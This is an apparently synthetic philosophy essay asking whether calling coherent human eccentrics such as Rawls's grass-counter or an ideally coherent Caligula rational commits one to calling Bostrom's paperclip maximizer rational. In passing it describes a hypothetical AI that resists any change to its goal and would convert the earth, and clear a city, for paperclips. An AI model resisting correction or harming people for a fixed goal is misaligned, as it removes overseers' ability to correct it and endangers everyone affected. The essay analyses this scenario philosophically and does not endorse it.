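# Does accepting coherent human eccentrics as rational mean accepting a rational paperclip maximizer?

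## What are the two cases, and what exactly is being asked?

Philosophers of practical reason study what people have reason to do and to want. One of their oldest disputes is whether a person's basic aims can be irrational in themselves, or whether only beliefs and choices of means can be. Philosophers on both sides use examples of imaginary people who have very odd aims but otherwise think well. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have imagined machines that fit much the same description. The question is whether anyone who accepts the odd person as rational has to accept the odd machine too.

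### The grass-counter and the paperclip maximizer

The best-known eccentric comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), Rawls imagined an intelligent man who enjoys nothing except counting the blades of grass on lawns and park squares of various shapes, and who supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls expected readers to look for another explanation, for instance that the man is neurotic, came to dislike human company early in life, and counts grass to avoid people. But Rawls concluded that if the man really can enjoy nothing else, and nobody can change that, then a rational plan of life for him will centre on counting grass, and counting grass is good for him.

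Rawls defined a person's good by the plan of life that would be rational for that person to follow. He also believed that people generally come to prefer more complex activities as their abilities grow, and he wanted the grass-counter example to show that his definition would survive even if this belief were false. His conclusion is therefore limited to the man's good and the man's plan. Other philosophers have since used the example to test whether a strange aim is by itself a failure of reason.

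The paperclip maximizer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought such an intellect could have a single, "completely arbitrary" goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. In his story, a well-meaning team of programmers badly misdesigns the machine's goal system, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little feeling, unlike a goal such as curing cancer.

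Nine years later Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set the paperclip machine beside one that calculates the digits of pi for ever and one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The sand-counter is very nearly Rawls's man over again. By this time the paperclip machine's goal had also shifted a little, from manufacturing paperclips to there being as many of them as possible in the part of the universe it could ever affect. That is the usual version now, and "paperclip maximizer" will mean a highly capable artificial agent whose only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible. (Bostrom's programmers design the goal. Developers today mostly train their systems instead, so in a modern telling the machine would pick up its aim in training.)

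A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The grass-counter wants the fees he earns from mathematics only so that he can go on counting. Similarly, the paperclip maximizer would want iron ore, electricity and its own survival only as means to making paperclips.

### Some worse company

Unlike the harmless grass-counter, the paperclip maximizer destroys the world. Anyone who compares them directly may call the machine irrational out of horror at what it does, but that horror doesn't settle whether its aim involves any mistake. Some of the other human eccentrics are a better match for the machine.

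David Hume gave the most extreme example in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. He thought that people may call a preference unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or a mistake about means, and that even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the belief.

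Another example is the ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants to torture people for fun and makes no error of fact or logic in wanting it. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces it to a 1999 article by the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The case involves no harm to anyone else. Parfit called this attitude Future Tuesday Indifference and thought it plainly irrational.

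Parfit's man is less clearly coherent. He minds pain on Tuesdays like anyone else, so when Tuesday begins he starts to regret what he arranged on Monday. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses this difficulty, which Sharon Street had raised in a paper defending the man. On this reading, the man's earlier and later selves are in conflict, and a reader who finds him irrational may be reacting to that conflict. Street proposed instead a man who stays indifferent on Tuesdays too, much as a monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. But it is doubtful that such a man suffers on Tuesdays at all, and it is hardly eccentric to avoid pain only on the days when it makes you suffer.

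Chappell proposed a version without either problem. The pain feels just as bad on a Tuesday, and the man discounts it purely because the day is a Tuesday. We could test whether someone is really like this by offering him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, with his mind altered so that he believes it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. A truly indifferent man would choose the intense suffering. Chappell finds him no less irrational.

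A coherent eccentric is an imagined agent whose aims are bizarre or repugnant, but whose beliefs are true and whose aims and choices are consistent with one another. Few actual people with strange obsessions would qualify, since most of them also want things that the obsession interferes with. The paperclip maximizer qualifies because its inventors describe it as meeting these conditions.

### What gives an agent a reason

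A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something. It differs from a cause. If the grass-counter took up counting because of a childhood fear of people, the fear explains why he counts, but it may not give him a normative reason to do so. Most of the disagreement about eccentrics follows from disagreement about where normative reasons come from.

Subjectivism is the view that an agent's reasons ultimately depend on that agent's own desires or values, perhaps after some correction. Street holds a version of it. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem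 of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts an example from Street in which a woman judges that she must get to Rome at once but doesn't realize that only a plane will get her there. She still has a reason to take the plane, because her judgment about Rome commits her to the means of getting there.

Not every theory of this family accepts the eccentrics as rational. Guardo contrasts Street with Christine Korsgaard, who also starts from the agent's own point of view but argues that certain moral judgments are true from every possible point of view. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula has overlooked something that his own point of view commits him to, and he is less coherent than he looks. Street, however, accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

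Objectivism is the view that some things give an agent reasons whatever that agent desires or values. An objectivist can say that the victim's agony is a reason for Caligula to stop, even if no amount of examining his own outlook would lead him to care. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) describes moral realism, the corresponding view about morality, as holding that moral truths, like the fact that the earth goes round the sun, do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them.

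Hopster's topic is moral truth, though, and being wicked is different from being irrational. Most people would readily call Caligula wicked, but whether he is also making a mistake in reasoning or in valuing is a further question. A subjectivist can answer no and still condemn him, fear him and lock him up. Likewise, calling the machine rational doesn't require anyone in this debate to approve of it turning the earth into paperclips.

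### Three things "rational" can mean

The word "rational" covers at least three different kinds of success, and the grass-counter can have some of them without the others.

Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, for example by having consistent preferences and taking the means to one's ends. Many of Rawls's requirements for a rational planner are structural. The planner's preferences between plans must be transitive (if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C), and once he has an objective he must choose the means that best achieve it. Rawls's man meets these requirements. He wants to count grass, needs an income to do it, and has found one that leaves him free to count.

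He would fail if his preferences ran in a circle. Suppose he prefers square lawns to round ones, round lawns to triangular ones, and triangular lawns to square ones, and will pay a penny each time to swap his lawn for one he prefers. If he starts with a square lawn, he pays to move to the triangular one, pays again for the round one, and pays a third time to get back to the square, which leaves him with the same lawn and three pence poorer. The same circle of preferences among careers or medical treatments would be just as faulty, so the problem is not that grass is a silly thing to care about.

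Being good at reaching one's goals is something else. The man with the circular preferences might still count more grass in a day than anyone alive. Another grass-counter might have perfectly orderly aims and be hopeless in practice: he loses his place, miscounts, and turns up when the park is shut. Bostrom has practical skill in mind when he talks about intelligence in machines, and he describes it as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" on purpose, because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit's man, he points out, could be superb at getting what he wants even if Parfit is right that he is irrational. (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, is about this skill.)

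Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, and it may rule out some final ends. Whether Rawls's original grass-counter is substantively rational depends on which reasons exist. Suppose that friendship, knowledge, or other people's suffering gives everyone some reason to care about it. Then the grass-counter fails to respond to a reason he has, however coherent his plans are and however well he carries them out. A subjectivist will reply that if nothing in his outlook would lead him to value friendship, even with full information and careful reflection, then he has no reason to value it.

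So the same man can be structurally rational, very effective, and (if the objectivist is right) substantively irrational. The paperclip maximizer is coherent and highly capable by stipulation. Its substantive rationality remains open, because the description doesn't settle whether there are reasons against caring only about paperclips, or whether those reasons apply to such an agent.

### The parity argument

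The argument that links the two cases is short:

1. The coherent human eccentric is not irrational.
2. Nothing relevant to rationality separates that person from a coherent paperclip maximizer.
3. So the paperclip maximizer is not irrational.

The conclusion follows as long as "irrational" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means only structurally irrational, the argument is sound but uninteresting, since both agents are coherent by definition. The argument is worth having if the word also covers substantive failure, because step 1 then claims that neither the grass-counter nor Caligula is failing to respond to any reason, which many objectivists will reject.

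Step 2 claims that the differences between a man in a park and a machine that is dismantling the planet don't affect whether their aims are irrational. The two differ in origin, material and power, and perhaps in whether they feel anything. Someone who wants to reject this step has to name a difference and explain why it matters to rationality in particular. Pointing out that the machine is more dangerous, for example, isn't enough. Hume's man would let the whole world be destroyed to save his finger, and if he isn't irrational, danger alone can't make the machine irrational.

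Step 3 would be trivially true if the paperclip maximizer were just a very elaborate thermostat. A thermostat is not irrational, because it isn't the sort of thing that has reasons or ignores them. Getting from "not irrational" to "rational" also requires assuming that the machine is an agent with ends of its own, and so can be assessed for rationality. The description of the paperclip maximizer includes that assumption, and a critic may well doubt that any real machine would satisfy it.

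The argument also works in reverse. Someone may start out convinced that an agent who would trade all life on earth for more paperclips must be making some terrible mistake about what matters. If they accept step 2, they must conclude that the coherent human eccentric is also making a mistake, and that those who excused him were wrong. Both arguments are equally valid, so choosing between them depends on whether a person is surer of the verdict about the human or the one about the machine.

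Two agents and two possible verdicts give four positions:

| The human eccentric | The paperclip maximizer | What this requires on step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not irrational | Not irrational | Can accept it |
| Irrational | Irrational | Can accept it |
| Not irrational | Irrational | Must reject it and find a difference that counts against the machine |
| Irrational | Not irrational | Must reject it and find a difference that counts against the person |

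Both mixed positions have some initial appeal. Someone who accepts only the person as rational might think that a human aim, however peculiar, belongs to a life that can go well or badly for the person living it, and that a trained-in target does not. Someone who accepts only the machine might think that the grass-counter neglects goods available to any human being, such as friendship, while the machine has no such goods to neglect.

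People who call both agents irrational must also decide how sure they can be about the paperclip maximizer. They can criticize Caligula by pointing to pain, which he knows from his own experience even if he doesn't care about it in others. They may have nothing similar to point to with the maximizer, since it may never have felt pain or been close to anyone. Their grounds for calling it irrational may be weaker as a result, or they may be just as good even though people feel less certain of them.

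## What does a subjectivist concede about the human eccentric?

The parity argument starts from the premise that coherent human eccentrics are not irrational. One of the fullest defences of this premise comes from Sharon Street, who calls her theory Humean constructivism. Her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" applies the theory to eccentrics including Caligula and Parfit's man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Whether her premise also covers a machine depends on why she accepts it.

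### Reasons from inside a point of view

Street holds that a reason is always a reason for somebody. Hopster, who sets out her theory in detail, gives the example of hearing a song by Prince. For Johnny this is a reason to turn up the volume and for Jackie it isn't, but neither has to be wrong.

But Johnny can be wrong about his own reasons, like the woman who had to get to Rome. His judgment has to hold up when checked against his other judgments about reasons, which Hopster calls his evaluative standpoint, given the non-normative facts (what exists and what causes what). He is right if he would still make the same judgment when fully coherent, imaginative and informed.

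Hopster illustrates how people can be mistaken about their reasons with the example of Laura, who sees bluefin tuna on a restaurant menu and takes that as a reason to order it. She may not know that bluefin is endangered, and would change her mind if she did. She may know this and believe that nobody should eat endangered species, but fail to connect the two while ordering. Or it may never have occurred to her that tuna could be a reason to order something else, because her parents ate it all the time. In each case she is mistaken by her own standards, and a friend could point out the mistake.

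Hopster assumes here that Laura cares about being well informed and imaginative. If she had no such concern, and nothing else she valued gave her a reason to use her imagination, then failing to use it would not be a mistake by her own lights. So even the standards for catching an eccentric's mistakes have to be ones that the eccentric accepts. (Desire theories that correct for full information write the correction into the theory instead.)

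Street's main argument for this view comes from evolution. Natural selection shaped human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If truths about reasons held regardless of anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. Constructivism requires no such coincidence, because it holds that these truths depend on what we already value.

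The same argument allows for eccentrics. Street, quoted by Hopster, lists some judgments that a creature could in principle start from: that infanticide is laudable, that plants are worth more than human beings, that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Our shared history led humans to start from other judgments. A creature with a different history might start from these, and according to constructivism its reasons would then follow from them.

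### Why Caligula has reason to torture

Applied to the ideally coherent Caligula, the theory gives its verdict in a few steps:

1. Caligula judges that the fun of torturing people gives him a reason to do it.
2. That judgment is correct if it survives scrutiny from his own evaluative standpoint, given the non-normative facts.
3. He has the facts right. He knows that torture causes pain and that other people will condemn and punish him, and he can think of plenty of other things to do for fun.
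4. Nothing else that he values, however carefully he reflects, tells against the judgment.
5. So the judgment survives, and he has reason to torture.

Steps 3 and 4 are true by stipulation, and they are very demanding. The historical Caligula probably didn't meet them. Hopster notes that he had a reputation for killing on a whim and none for being reflective or well informed, so he may well have been wrong about his reasons even by his own standards. Street thinks that somebody could meet step 4, but Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think that nobody could.

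Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject her theory. Hopster cites Michael Bratman's remark that we ordinarily seem to think Caligula has no reason to torture people, however wholeheartedly he supports doing so. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, objects more broadly that personal consistency can't account for the authority of moral claims. In one of Kantymir's examples, a parent berates a child in public. An onlooker wants the parent to stop because nobody should speak to a child that way, not because the onlooker is uncomfortable. If the parent were perfectly consistent, Street could still object to the behaviour, but she couldn't say that the parent had missed a reason to stop.

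*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post, summarises several of Street's replies from her article of the same name. She says that the rest of us needn't share Caligula's reason and that we may prevent him from acting on it. Both points are compatible with his having the reason, so they don't answer the objection. She also says that hardly any actual human being could be so coherent, which is true, but the objectors never supposed that he was a real person. Her remaining reply is that if we imagined this Caligula in full and vivid detail, his having such a reason would probably seem less shocking.

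Imagining the coherent Caligula in detail may weaken the intuition that he is overlooking a reason not to torture people. Readers who picture a Roman emperor also picture a man who had parents, fears pain and has been at someone else's mercy. It is hard to believe that such a man has no attitudes that would give him a reason not to torture. But the coherent Caligula can't have this background or these fears if they would lead him to change his mind. Hopster suggests that he may not share our evolutionary history or know our social practices. Street wrote in her 2009 paper that a coherent eccentric, accurately imagined, will look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". Hopster thinks that we should arguably suspend our intuitions about what such a being has reason to do.

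According to a reader's comment on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Lesson 7 of Street's 2009 paper is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions about moral reasons, because moral reasons may differ from the reasons someone has overall. The commenter suggests that Caligula might then be acting immorally whatever anyone's attitudes are, and yet have no reason to stop. Or he might not be a moral agent at all, and be more like a cleverer shark or crocodile. Hopster prefers the second view, which concedes more than it seems to, because we don't call crocodiles wicked and so couldn't call Caligula wicked either. The drawback of calling him immoral is that he could agree that torture is immoral and ask, with some justification, why that should matter to him.

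The subjectivist must also concede something about people who reform. Hopster discusses a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who has come to despise his old racism and wants to say that he was mistaken about his reasons at the time. On Street's theory, he was mistaken only if something in his outlook back then already counted against the racism. Hopster thinks there may well have been something of the kind. If there wasn't, Hopster argues, the man is confused when he criticises his earlier self for missing a reason that he could not have found. By the same reasoning, a coherent Caligula who reformed could regret the harm he had done, but he could not say that he had been wrong about his reasons at the time. This is arguably harder to accept than the verdict on Caligula himself, because actual people do change their values and look back on their past in this way.

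### Indy, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays

Parfit's man hurts nobody else, so Lesson 7 doesn't help with his case, and moral horror can't explain why he seems irrational. This makes him a better test of whether coherence is enough for rationality.

Parfit's man, as first described, minds his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives, and Street thinks this puts his earlier and later selves in conflict. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* says it is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. His apparent irrationality may then be closer to one agent mistreating another. For a constructivist, the Monday self and the Tuesday self each have the reasons that follow from their own standpoint, and there is no single coherent eccentric to assess.

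Street's alternative is a character called Indy, who stays indifferent through Tuesday as well. To make him easier to imagine, Street gives him a regular psychological cycle, perhaps the result of a bizarre evolutionary past. During one part of the cycle, which happens to fall on Tuesdays, he feels detached from pain, like the monk on the hot coals. He notices the pain but stays calm, and he is just as calm when he looks ahead to it on Monday or remembers it on Wednesday. So Indy schedules his painful operations for Tuesdays, which seems quite sensible once we know about the cycle.

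Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he had stopped caring about his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His belief about the day would follow from his detachment, whereas Parfit's man disregards a coming pain because it will fall on a Tuesday. Indy's pain also feels different on Tuesdays, so his preference may be a response to that difference and not to the date.

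Chappell's own version of the man discounts Tuesday pain purely because of the date, so pain will feel as agonising as ever if he wrongly thinks it is Wednesday. Chappell's test offers a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday, and it may therefore involve deceiving him about the date. An experience machine, a device that produces experiences directly, would deliver the suffering on either day. The truly indifferent man chooses the intense suffering, and Chappell asks what Indy would choose. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. This had never come up before because his constitution always protected him. If he chooses the intense suffering, he has the attitude Parfit described, but he no longer looks reasonable, because he looked reasonable only when we thought he wouldn't suffer.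 Either way, Chappell concludes, Street has not made genuine Future Tuesday Indifference seem any less irrational.

### What could Street answer?

She could let Indy choose the moderate suffering. Her theory would easily explain that choice, because Indy values not suffering and so has reason to avoid it on any day. But then he would no longer be an example of Future Tuesday Indifference, and she would need a different example to defend it.

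Street might instead deny that Chappell's man is coherent. While the machine is running, he is in agony and wants it to stop. If wanting it to stop is part of what suffering is, then his attitude on Tuesday conflicts with the choice he made on Monday. But Chappell has a good response, which is that the man minds the pain on Tuesday only because the machine has given him a false belief about the date. Street's theory requires us to correct false beliefs before we consult someone's standpoint. If we told him it was Tuesday, he would presumably agree that the pain didn't matter, so he would be coherent by Street's own method.

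Parfit complained that the preference is arbitrary, since a pain is no less bad for falling on a Tuesday. A constructivist can use this complaint if the man himself believes that he should treat like cases alike and that the day of the week makes no relevant difference, because he would then be breaking his own rule. But he might sincerely think that the day is relevant. Parfit also imagined someone who cares greatly about the people within a mile of him and hardly at all about anyone further away. Street can likewise call the one-mile limit a mistake only if something else in that person's outlook counts against it.

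That leaves the subjectivist to accept that Chappell's man has reason to choose the intense suffering, because the choice fits all his other judgments. She could add, as Hopster does about Caligula, that we have never met anyone like this and that our sense of his irrationality may be a poor guide. She could also ask Chappell what a creature would have to be like for the name of a day to decide whether agony mattered to it. One commenter on Chappell's post agreed that this version of the man seems irrational, but noticed filling in details that the story leaves open and that careful thought might rule out.

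The subjectivist can consistently accept the verdict, and this seems to be her best answer. But she then loses the support she got from Indy's case, where we could see the point of his choice. Our only reason to think that Chappell's man chooses rationally is that her theory implies it.

### Conceding on principle and conceding case by case

Two people can both say that the grass-counter is rational and mean different things by it. One concedes this on principle, because he thinks rationality requires nothing of anyone's aims except coherence, and the grass-counter's aims are coherent. The other has no general theory and concedes case by case. She imagines the quiet of the park and the satisfaction of finishing a lawn, and decides that a man could live like that without making any mistake.

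A subjectivist who concedes on principle must accept every coherent agent as rational, including Caligula, Chappell's man and, if it has aims of its own, the paperclip maximizer. Someone who concedes case by case has accepted only the grass-counter as rational, so she can find Chappell's man baffling and call him irrational without contradicting herself. In reply to the parity argument, she can ask whether the machine shares the features that made the grass-counter intelligible to her, such as his enjoyment.

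We can find out which kind of concession someone is making by describing an eccentric who is coherent but remains unintelligible however much we say about him. Chappell's man comes close. Anyone who concedes on principle has to accept him as rational, however strange he seems.

By this test Street concedes on principle, because her definition of a reason refers to the agent's own judgments and the facts and doesn't require that anyone else be able to understand the agent. Hopster likewise treats a constructivist as committed to the verdict on Caligula before any imagining begins.

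She may imagine the eccentrics in such detail to answer an objection, by showing that her theory's verdicts are less incredible than they first appear. The theory itself rests on the argument from evolution. If one of the eccentrics still seemed irrational even when described in detail, this would count somewhat against the theory, but its verdict on him would stay the same.

Indy and Caligula don't strongly support the principle that coherence is enough for rationality, though someone might infer it if every coherent eccentric turns out to be acceptable once we imagine him properly. Indy seems reasonable because he turns out to want to avoid suffering, as most people do, and that tells us little about an agent who shares none of our aims. With Caligula, the extra detail makes him so unlike us that we stop trusting our reaction to him. The same could easily happen with a machine, but that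 would be a reason to withhold judgment rather than to accept the machine as rational.

Hume accepts the eccentric on principle, since he thinks that no preference is in itself contrary to reason. Rawls also relies on a principle, though less obviously, because he expects readers to consider whether the grass-counter is neurotic before they accept him. Those doubts are about whether the description of the man is true. Once we grant that he can enjoy nothing else and that nobody can change this, Rawls's definition of a person's good implies that counting grass is good for him. This principle is narrower than Street's because it concerns only what is good for a person. Rawls applied it to a man who enjoys something, so extending it to an agent that enjoys nothing would take a further argument.

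Some people who share Street's general approach don't accept her principle. For example, exapologist likes a version in which reasons come from the basic evaluative judgments of a species and apply to all its members. On that version, a human Caligula might have a reason to stop, while a coherent alien would not, although exapologist allows that members of a species differ somewhat in what they basically value.

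Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, defends Humean constructivism against the objection from coherent but perverse agents, such as a man whose values give him reason to creep up on people at night and slash them to pieces. Mitchell thinks constructivists can fully answer the objection without conceding that their theory has counter-intuitive results here. But Mitchell also explores a version of the theory that counts only the evaluations someone holds during peak experiences, which are short episodes of great joy and apparent insight, such as feeling boundless love for all conscious creatures while watching the sun rise from the top of Kilimanjaro. If the slasher would not still value slashing people at such a moment, that value would no longer give him a reason. On this version, a man could be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about what he has reason to do.

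Subjectivists can therefore accept the grass-counter without agreeing that coherence is enough for everyone. Street does agree, and her concession extends to any agent with an evaluative standpoint, whether or not that standpoint evolved. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) describes the core intuition of constructivism as the idea that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. If a paperclip maximizer has commitments of that kind, Street has to treat it as she treats Caligula. If it only behaves as though it had them, then on her theory it has no reasons to be right or wrong about.

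## Do the differences between the person and the machine matter?

Step 2 of the parity argument allows no relevant difference between the human eccentric and the paperclip maximizer, but there are some obvious candidates. The machine got its aim from a training process that somebody else ran. It has only one aim. And it has none of the boredom or doubt that we would expect in a man who spent his life on lawns. (Suppose for now that it really does have an aim.)

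A difference between the man and the machine might make the machine's aim irrational even though the man's is not, which would refute step 2. Or it might only affect how sure we can be that an agent is as coherent as the story claims. If a friend with a family said he now cared only about grass, we would doubt that he was a coherent eccentric, but our doubt wouldn't show that coherent eccentrics are irrational.

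### Where the aim came from

A natural objection is that the machine's aim isn't really its own. Its drive to make paperclips came from a training process that engineers ran, whereas the grass-counter's love of counting grew out of his own life.

But people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and these gave the man whatever dispositions led to his interest in grass. If an aim is irrational whenever something outside the agent produced it, every human aim is irrational too. Anyone who makes this complaint therefore needs a way to tell bad origins from ordinary ones.

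The American moral philosopher Richard Brandt offered a test for whether a desire is rational in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the test applies to intrinsic desires, which are desires for final ends. We repeatedly confront such a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it doesn't need a therapist. Nobody may use prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or induced relaxation, because these could bring in someone else's values. The desire is irrational if it would not survive this process and rational if it would, though by "rational" Brandt meant only that it isn't irrational to have it.

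Brandt used a theory of learning to explain why facts could weaken a person's desire for something they want for its own sake. Adrian Piper describes the theory in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. On this theory, some experiences are pleasant from birth, and we come to want other things because they accompany those experiences or resemble something we already like. In Piper's example, an infant associates condensed milk with nurture and grows into an adult who craves condensed milk and neglects friendship. The adult can try to weaken the craving by repeatedly reminding himself that milk and affection are different things that happened to go together in his childhood. On Brandt's view, the craving is irrational if doing this would make it fade.

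Brandt was especially suspicious of four sources of desire, which Piper illustrates. The first is false belief, as when someone wants to be a stockbroker to please his parents, who turn out to care more about his happiness than his income. The second is advertising or cultural bias, where the person has no experience of the thing he wants. The third is generalizing from untypical examples, as when a single bite puts someone off all dogs. The fourth is severe early deprivation, which may produce a lasting drive, such as a hunger for power after a powerless childhood.

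Training could resemble some of these. Suppose developers rewarded a system for making paperclips in a stationery factory, where everybody wanted more paperclips, and the system came to want more paperclips everywhere. This looks a lot like the condensed milk case. But the adult with the craving also wants affection, and the milk is a poor substitute for it. The paperclip maximizer, by stipulation, doesn't want paperclips as a substitute for anything deeper. If we told it the whole history of its training, it could agree that the link between paperclips and anyone's approval was an accident of that factory, and still want just as many paperclips.

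Brandt didn't think a suspicious origin was enough to make a desire irrational. He saw that almost every learned desire could look irrational if the test were only whether reflection could conceivably weaken it. His examples, in a passage Piper quotes, include a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and the desire for one's own happiness. So he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection ["would actually diminish it"], as Piper quotes him. A suspicious origin is therefore a reason to test a desire, but the result determines whether the desire is irrational. Piper doubts that the result will often be the one Brandt expected. For example, a rich man who reflects on his early poverty may congratulate himself and want money even more.

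Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, reaches a similar view about well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person living it. His example is a man who watches late-night infomercials and comes to want a vacuum-powered haircutting system. Often such a desire is gone by the time the parcel arrives, and then the man gains nothing from getting it. But if he is glad to have it and stays glad, Heathwood thinks it benefits him, whatever we think of the advertising. The paperclip maximizer's desire for paperclips, unlike many desires created by infomercials, never fades.

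The origin of a desire can also matter less over time. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, compares desires with a belief that begins in prejudice but is later supported by good evidence. The belief is then rational despite how it started, and Shope criticizes Brandt for ignoring the possibility that the same could happen with desires. It is less clear what could later justify a desire for paperclips. An objectivist would want the machine to discover something good about them. A subjectivist can only ask whether the desire fits the rest of the machine's outlook, which it already does.

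### Irrational, or only unfree?

Some philosophers hold that autonomy, or governing your own life, depends partly on how you acquired your desires. So the complaint about origins can also be a complaint about autonomy.

Two men might both want to spend their lives counting grass. One came to this aim gradually. The other got it overnight from a hypnotist working for a grass-seed company, who also removed everything in him that conflicted with it. From then on, the two men have the same aims and the same relevant beliefs. On a historical view of autonomy, only the first man governs his own life, because he came to counting by himself. That seems right. We would feel sorry for the hypnotised man and be angry with the company.

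But it is hard to see how he could be less rational than the other man. They draw the same conclusions from the same facts and would give the same answers to any argument against counting. If one of them is missing a reason to stop counting, the other is missing it too. So the historical view implies only that he is unfree. To conclude that he is irrational, we would need to add that a rational aim must have the right kind of history.

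Someone might defend this addition by comparing ends with beliefs. A man who believes something only because a hypnotist planted it has no good grounds for the belief, even if it is true. But grounds for a belief are signs that it is true, and a subjectivist doesn't think final ends have to be correct. The comparison is more useful to an objectivist, but if there is no good reason to devote a life to counting grass, the objectivist should criticize both men, including the one who was never hypnotized.

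The charge of being unfree may even be weaker against the machine than against the hypnotised man. The hypnotist overrode things the man already cared about, but if training gave the machine its first and only aim, there were no earlier values to override. (A machine that cared about something else before its developers retrained it would be more like the man.) One could reply that a machine with no earlier values was never autonomous, but this is still a point about freedom rather than rationality.

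The origin of an aim does matter as evidence. A new obsession in an adult will usually clash with the rest of his life, so finding out about the hypnotist should make us doubt that his aims fit together. Finding out that engineers rewarded a machine for making paperclips should instead make us doubt that paperclips are exactly what it learned to want.

### One aim or many

Idealization means correcting an agent's desires by imagining the agent fully informed, coherent and reflective. A person usually has many competing desires, so there is plenty to correct, but there seems to be nothing to correct in a machine with a single aim.

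A milder grass-counter, who also gives some weight to company and comfort, illustrates the difference. He rates each possible day from 0 to 10 on all three, multiplies each rating by a weight for how much he cares about it, and adds up the results. His weights start at 0.80 for counting, 0.05 for company and 0.15 for comfort. He cares little about company because other children mocked him at school, and he has believed ever since that people in general despise him. Then he learns that the regulars at his local park rather like him, and they remind him often enough that his dread fades. His weight for company rises to 0.35 and his weight for counting falls to 0.50.

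| Plan for the day | Counting | Company | Comfort | Total, old weights | Total, new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine hours alone in a distant park | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7.70 | 5.30 |
| Six hours in the local park, with lunch among the regulars | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.05 | 6.35 |

He used to prefer the distant park and now prefers the local one, though the ratings in the table haven't changed. He has changed his mind about which kind of day is better.

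The paperclip maximizer ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. Suppose it expects 10 million paperclips from building at one mine and 8 million from building at another, so it chooses the first. If it then learns that the ore there is poor and would yield only 6 million, it switches to the second mine, still ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips. It values a plan at the sum of *p(s)* × *n(s)* over every way *s* that things might turn out, where *p(s)* is the probability of *s* and *n(s)* is the number of paperclips the plan would then produce. New facts can change its estimates of either number, but they don't lead it to value anything besides paperclips. If it learns that there is a city on top of the ore, it considers only how having to clear the city would affect the number of paperclips it can make.

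So the man's ends look open to correction and the machine's do not. But a follower of Hume could say that the man wanted friendly company all along and was wrong about whether the regulars would provide it. In that case his basic desires never changed, the weights in the table partly reflected his mistake, and the new information only showed him a better means, as it did for the machine. Donald Hubin takes a similar approach. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Hubin thinks that someone's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted is a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. If we can explain every correction this way, the man and the machine differ only in how many basic desires they have.

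Heathwood describes a version of Rawls's grass-counter who, like the machine, has a single aim. He wants only to count blades of grass, all day, every day, and has no hidden liking for company that better information could bring out. If we accept him as rational, we can't reject the machine for having a single aim. Rejecting him means giving up step 1 of the parity argument, at least for eccentrics as extreme as he is.

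A paperclip maximizer is coherent without effort, because it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and a ranking by number can't be circular. A person who reconciles six conflicting loves has achieved something the maximizer hasn't. But the maximizer has no conflicts to reconcile, so lacking that achievement is not a failure of coherence.

### Passing the test too easily

The paperclip maximizer passes Brandt's test. It would keep its aim however often and vividly we showed it the facts about the city, so the aim is rational by Brandt's definition.

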